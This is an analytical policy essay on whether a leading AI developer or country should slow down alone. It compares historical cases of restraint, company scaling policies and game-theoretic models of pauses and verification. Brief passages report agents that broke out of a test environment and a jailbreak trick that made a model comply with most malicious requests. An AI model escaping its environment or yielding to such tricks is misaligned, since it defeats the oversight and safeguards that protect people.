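In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Berg's group worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

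Researchers in several countries observed the pause, even though American laboratories had a short lead and a few European groups about to enter the field might have used the time to overtake them. Seven months later, about 140 scientists, including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with safety precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and deferred only the most dangerous experiments. Most of the work could restart as soon as laboratories had suitable facilities.

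The researchers shared the fear, since they would have been the first people infected. They also had little to gain by cheating, because biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the breach. Few laboratories had the skills, most depended on public funding, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

Scientists followed the rules less strictly once there was money to be made. In 1977, while racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before federal officials approved it. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work. Harvard researchers took their insulin project to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company, beat both groups to human insulin in 1978 by using genes that its collaborators had built from chemicals. The strictest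 rules did not apply to genes made this way.

The pause did not restrain governments that wanted weapons either. While Soviet biologists were at Asilomar discussing how to use the new methods safely, the Soviet state was building Biopreparat to make weapons with them.

### What separated the cases

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Value of a breach to a rival | Leader's time to restart | Did rivals share the fear? |
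|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, had the US waited | Tests, but not research | High | 25 to 32 months, on York's dates | Soviet leaders did not |
| Test moratorium | Large tests, but not preparations | Moderate | Two weeks underground, eight months in the atmosphere | Partly |
| Biological weapons | Hardly at all | Low against a nuclear power | Probably years | Soviet leaders did not |
| Recombinant DNA | Usually, on publication | Low at first | Almost none | Yes |

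Visibility and restart time have to be judged together, because a leader that needs two years to restart must see a rival coming much earlier than one that can restart in a month. In York's worst case, the timing is tight. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have given 27 months' warning of a true hydrogen bomb, and the United States would have needed 25 to 32 months to build its own. The plan looked safe because producing weapons in quantity would have taken extra time.

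An AI leader that stopped would keep its chips and, if its researchers stayed, could restart sooner than a bomb programme could. But it would get less warning of a rival's progress. Developing a model produces no fallout, and a rival could use a new model internally for months, so hidden AI research is more like Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme, than a bomb test. A rival would also want AI much more than any nuclear power wanted germ weapons.

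In the two cases where the Soviet Union cheated or might have raced ahead, the United States could fall back on its atomic bombs to deter an attack with hydrogen bombs or germs. It is much less clear whether a country that fell behind in AI would have as good a fallback, although its nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion.

A follower may also refuse to accept limits while it is behind. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China now has the opposite incentive, because being behind leaves it exposed to an American attack. The Soviet example is complicated by 1958, when the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing before the United States did, despite being well behind. However, it had just finished a series of tests, so it had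 the least to lose by stopping then.

### The restraint that nobody remembers

These four cases are a poor sample because they are famous and three of them involve the same two governments during the same rivalry. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that famous cases also make restraint look rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that governments built better than the ones they dropped, and later readers tend to assume the dropped ones would never have worked.

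Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint. They include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries have started or considered. The United States also gave up on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964. Russia announced its own in 2018, so in that case the leader's restraint did not put it at a disadvantage for more than half a century.

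A long list can mislead in the other direction. Governments dropped many of these projects because they cost too much, officials quarrelled, or something else did the job better. Early electric cars, another of Maas's examples, lost to petrol partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Such cases are weak evidence about leaders who give up something they badly want. To estimate how often that kind of restraint succeeds, a historian would need to list technologies that a leader wanted and was able to build, then trace what rivals did after it held back. Nobody has done this, and secret programmes would make the list incomplete.

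Maas is cautious about applying the record to AI. Unilateral restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it had any profitable use, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies are developing it at once. It comes closest to meeting the condition of public dislike. Ferguson cites a recent poll in which 76 percent of Americans wanted AI regulated.

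## Whether a leader should hold back alone

An AI leader that holds back can't count on what protected earlier leaders, such as an overwhelming arsenal or rivals who shared its fear. If less careful rivals reach the same capability a few months later, restraint does little except change who gets there first. The danger remains, but it now comes from a developer with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer has lost revenue and influence. So someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think the most careful company would be wrong to stop.

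This objection assumes that followers will reach the same capabilities even if the leader holds back, and that they will be less careful. The short lags of 2026 support the first assumption. In support of the second, Anthropic's *2028* reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a common trick for getting round safeguards made a DeepSeek model comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse, so they are weaker evidence about which country's developers would lose control of a model. The agents that broke out of a test environment in July belonged to OpenAI, an American developer.

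Followers reason the same way. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own programming skill within a year. Liu writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still develop and end his career. The argument can be correct for each developer individually even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

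### What companies promise to do alone

Company safety policies have increasingly allowed for this objection. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, except in extreme emergencies. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the American government to act.

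OpenAI adopted a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but the clause allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone else.

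In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its general promise to pause alone. The third version of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept a promise to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. A developer with a clear lead can slow down without being overtaken immediately. But the leading American companies overtake one another every few weeks, so Anthropic could rarely be sure that the promise applied.

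Anthropic gave much the same reason in June for not pausing immediately. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one company would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that was needed. It wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead.

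The July staff statement likewise asked for the means to slow down together, rather than for any one company to stop. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. That complaint is weak against a single company, which can stop only its own work, and stronger against the companies as a group, although Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

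### A test for holding back

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the leader races, and *p′* the risk if it holds back and still arrives first. Let *q* be the chance that holding back lets the follower arrive first, and *f* the risk in that case. Holding back carries a total risk of (1 − *q*)*p′* + *qf*, which is less than *p* if

(1 − *q*)(*p* − *p′*) > *q*(*f* − *p*).

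The left side is the reduction in risk if the leader stays ahead, and the right side is the increase in risk if the follower overtakes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. With invented values of 0.3 for *p*, 0.2 for *p′* and 0.5 for *f*, restraint lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the leader stays ahead and raises it by 20 if the follower overtakes, so it reduces the overall risk only if *q* is below one third.

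The table gives the highest acceptable chance of being overtaken for other invented values, with the risk from racing still at 30 percent.

| Risk if the leader holds back and stays first | Follower's risk 40% | Follower's risk 50% | Follower's risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 10% | 67% | 50% | 25% |

Someone who thinks the follower's victory would almost certainly be a disaster should accept only a small chance of that victory, unless restraint makes the leader's own work much safer. The test also assumes that a leader at full speed is certain to win. If the follower in the first example had a 10 percent chance of beating a leader at full speed, racing would carry a 32 percent risk of disaster, and the leader could accept up to a 40 percent chance of being overtaken if it held back.

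For a single American company, *q* is close to 1 for any long halt, because its domestic rivals are only weeks behind. But those rivals may be about as careful as it is. If *q* is 0.9 and the rival's risk is also 30 percent, stopping lowers the total risk from 30 percent to 29 percent. If the rival's risk is 32 percent, stopping raises the total to almost 31 percent. A company that stops alone therefore changes the danger very little in either direction and loses a great deal itself.

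A country has more room to hold back, because its rival is unlikely to overtake it during a halt much shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. It can also watch its rival and speed up again if necessary, which is how the AI Futures Project proposes to use the American lead. How much this lowers *q* depends on whether the country notices the rival's progress in time.

The answer also depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is misuse by criminals, withholding a model gives defenders time even if a follower is certain to build its own version, as with Claude Mythos. If the danger is losing control of AI, a delay helps to the extent that researchers learn how to prevent it. If the danger is that an authoritarian government will dominate others, delay alone helps little, and losing the lead could itself be the harm.

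### What a paused leader could do with the time

A leader that is several months ahead can spend some of that time on safety and still stay ahead. Amodei dismisses a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. But he considers current models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong.

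Gan simulates what such a pause might be worth during the 18-month transition to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a follower racing six months behind. In the simulation, racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe on the leader's side alone, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Safety research accumulates, making every later model less dangerous.

The results depend on what happens after one country finishes. In the table's first column of results, the danger from both countries ends once one finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI defensively. In the second, the follower continues until it finishes too.

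| What the leader does | Risk if first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Races, but raises safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capabilities and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
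| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |

A 12-month pause with safety research cuts the risk from 80 to 29 percent if the danger ends once the first developer arrives, but only from 99 to 94 percent if the follower carries on. The replacement objection is therefore strongest if a careful winner cannot protect others from a careless latecomer, and nobody knows whether a winner could. Defensive AI might repair software quickly enough to stop a rival's hacking model, but it is harder to see how it would prevent an accident inside a foreign laboratory without also giving its owner great power over other countries.

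A pause is worth much less if the leader doesn't use the time for safety. Pausing while using every chip to serve customers leaves the risk at 71 percent, whereas racing but using a quarter of computing power for safety lowers it to 57 percent. In the model's formulas, a year in which all research goes into safety removes almost nine-tenths of the danger from each later AI model. If real safety research is much less effective than this, a pause would achieve correspondingly less.

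The last two rows show how slowing down at the wrong time can backfire. A risk ceiling and a ban on using recent models for research both slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then draws closer, and two countries have very dangerous models for longer. Both rules resemble options that the AI Futures Project proposed in the summer. The group had considered risk limits the ideal, but by December it opposed them for now and favoured caps on research computing power.

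The leader can also reduce the danger from the follower directly. Gan simulated a follower that carries on but absorbs half of the leader's progress in safety. In that case, the longest safe pause cut the total risk from 94 percent to 47 percent. Publishing safety research would probably do more good in that situation than another few months of delay, provided that the follower used the research and that it didn't also improve capabilities.

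These results are for an imagined scenario and use risk figures that are judgements. When Gan lengthens the transition from 18 to 36 months, a unilateral pause still lowers the risk, but only from 87 to 49 percent under the more favourable assumption.

### A leader that stops also slows its followers

An American halt would also delay Chinese developers to the extent that they depend on American work, whereas the objection assumes a fixed arrival date for the follower. In the test, the delay lowers *q* for a halt of a given length. It also gives safety researchers outside the leading country more time, even if the leader is eventually overtaken.

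If Chinese developers depend heavily enough on American work, the United States could achieve much of what people want from an international agreement by acting alone. mtslive suggests that this might be nearly as effective as global action, and much faster, but calls the idea speculation without much empirical support. The case for acting alone is weaker if Chinese developers get only about a third of their progress from American work, as Mansfield's figures for equally able firms would suggest.

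By the same reasoning, racing has a bigger downside than it seems to, because a leader that moves faster also speeds up its followers. Amodei acknowledged in November that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He defends leading as a way to spread good practice. When job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the measure.

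Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better practice, and that its own practice is still far from good enough. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. A company that slipped from first to second among American developers would therefore lose less influence over safety than the objection assumes. This is less true of a company that fell too far behind to attract researchers or study the most advanced models.

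### How bad it would be to come second

Estimates of *f*, the danger if the follower wins, depend partly on politics. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that China's government already uses AI for censorship and repression, and that stronger systems would remove its need for human enforcers. It also thinks an army could start using a new AI capability within weeks, so even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

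Anthropic wants to extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months, partly for safety. It argues that when rivals are close, companies release models with less testing and governments hesitate to regulate. A larger lead would relieve that pressure. The argument supports tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, but it does not require the leader to develop AI as fast as it can. A country that gained an extra year and used all of it to stay further ahead would get none of the safety benefit.

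In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

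In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity were those that spread them through their economies, often by training large numbers of engineers, and not necessarily those that invented them. If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' delay at the frontier matters little. But Ding's cases unfolded over decades, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that might speed up its own development, or about a hacking tool that its first owner could use immediately.

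*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues more broadly that racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can, is not in a country's own interest. They argue that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leave safety researchers too little time. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, who might still have nuclear weapons. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. In terms of the test, they put *p* higher than advocates of racing do and think losing would do less harm, both of which favour restraint. Their argument is weakest if one side's AI could disable the other's nuclear forces, because coming second would then be far more dangerous.

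### What rivals know about each other

How much capability a leader can give up for safety also depends on what the competitors know and how much they fear each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. Each team also has a degree of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

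With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's safety in equilibrium is

safety = lead / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more than this, the follower would prefer to cut its own safety and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, so there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 40 percent, and so does doubling the lead.

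The follower decides whether to take the gamble, so the more it fears the leader's victory, the less the leader can do for safety, unless the lead also grows. Anthropic's warnings about a Chinese victory therefore leave out how much the follower fears a victory by the leader. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, writes that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

The model also implies that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. If two teams had an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and neither team knew its own or its rival's capability, both would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster would be 50 percent. If both capabilities were public, the leader's safety would equal its lead, which averages one third, and the risk would rise to 67 percent. The risk would be higher because close races would be common,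 and a leader that knew a rival was right behind it would give up nearly all its safety to stay in front.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a more mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Competitors take more risk when they discover that a rival is close, but less when they discover that it is far ahead or far behind. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

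Public benchmarks show fairly well where the leading AI companies stand. Reports that three American companies are within weeks of each other could make all three less careful, while reliable evidence that China was a year behind could make it easier for the United States to hold back. Such evidence is scarce, because the models that matter most may be ones no outsider has tested.

### Whether rivals would hold back too

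Restraint is easier to justify if it leads rivals to do the same. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. Even if China did not follow at first, America's experience of regulating AI at home could make a later agreement work better.

American companies have shown some signs of reciprocity. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Anthropic had committed alone to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei reports that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own training after the July breach, but it was responding to an accident rather than making an offer to rivals.

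A company can easily say it supports a slowdown, and outside evaluators do not slow it down much. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down at the same time keeps its lead, so its rivals have some reason to suspect its motives even when its concern is sincere.

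Advocates of restraint disagree about how best to persuade China. Anthropic believes that talks are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead, which gives it more influence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's opposite advice, which is that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The project would have American developers resume only if talks failed and China was determined to race, and then proceed as slowly as they could without losing.

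A pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech because it requires a greater sacrifice, but only if China could see it. Soviet officials assumed that Nixon had hidden the American germ weapons programme rather than ended it, and Chinese officials could similarly suspect that American companies were secretly continuing unpublished research they claimed to have paused. Evaluators inside the companies would help to confirm a pause, though a foreign government might not trust American evaluators. Anthropic's approach has a different weakness. A much larger American lead could frighten China into racing harder instead of negotiating.

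### What the proposals of late 2026 would gain

The gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it asks of everyone suggests roughly how far a company thinks it can slow down by itself. In November, Amodei proposed a law barring companies from using a much stronger model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself agreed to try waiting 14 days. Lifland estimates the median delay each measure would cause.

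| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout the transition | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to one model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much progress it prevents.

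A delay of two to four weeks is shorter than the usual gap between leading American companies, so a leader that waited that long alone would usually stay ahead. But it is far too short to test whether safety research can keep up. A longer wait would use up more of the four-to-eight-month American lead over China, but a national rule requiring it would at least apply to all American developers at once.

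Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any lead the United States could have. The United States might be able to act alone if a year is enough, but if safety takes five, acting alone could at best allow time to negotiate.

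### Why an agreement would also run out of time

A mutual pause avoids the replacement problem while both sides comply. In Gan's simulations, if the danger ends once the first country arrives, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly less than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. An agreement's main advantage is that it can last longer. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, whereas a leader pausing alone would be overtaken after 12 months. But if each country later finishes its own development regardless of the other, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79 percent.

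Each country would also be tempted to cheat. Gan treats this as a game in which each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is just enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the cheater's average payoff to 2.5. Inspections would not need to be perfect, though at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still avoid timely detection about two times in three.

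The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because both keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's paused models. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries' best models would not have changed.

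An inspection system that was adequate at the start could therefore fail later. If inspectors took ten months to discover cheating, a follower that began on the first day would still be two months from drawing level when they caught it, but one that began a year later would have drawn level more than a month earlier. To give the same protection, inspectors would have to work faster as the pause went on, which would cost each country more. With Gan's invented costs, monitoring at the start uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. After about 19 months it uses up the whole gain, and neither country has a reason to continue.

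Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, but doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from starting at all. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, and could verify it, the agreement would last about 25 months. A slower build-up of chips would help too, since an agreement lasts only 11 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. The AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement includes a five-year pause, so some of these improvements would have to be larger than those Gan tested.

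How much of the follower's progress is independent matters here, as it does for a unilateral pause. Gan's estimate of 19 months is based on diffusion supplying about four-fifths of the follower's progress, which is probably too high for China. If diffusion supplies 61 percent, the agreement lasts eight months, and if it supplies 41 percent, the agreement lasts two and a half. If the follower could keep pace entirely through its own research, the leader would have too little time for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

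Fear of the race can also undermine an agreement. The game's payoffs assume that racing carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. When Gan substitutes the 80 percent risk from the simulations, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to resume would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable. Monitoring becomes too expensive after a little over ten months, which leaves about four months in which an agreement could hold.
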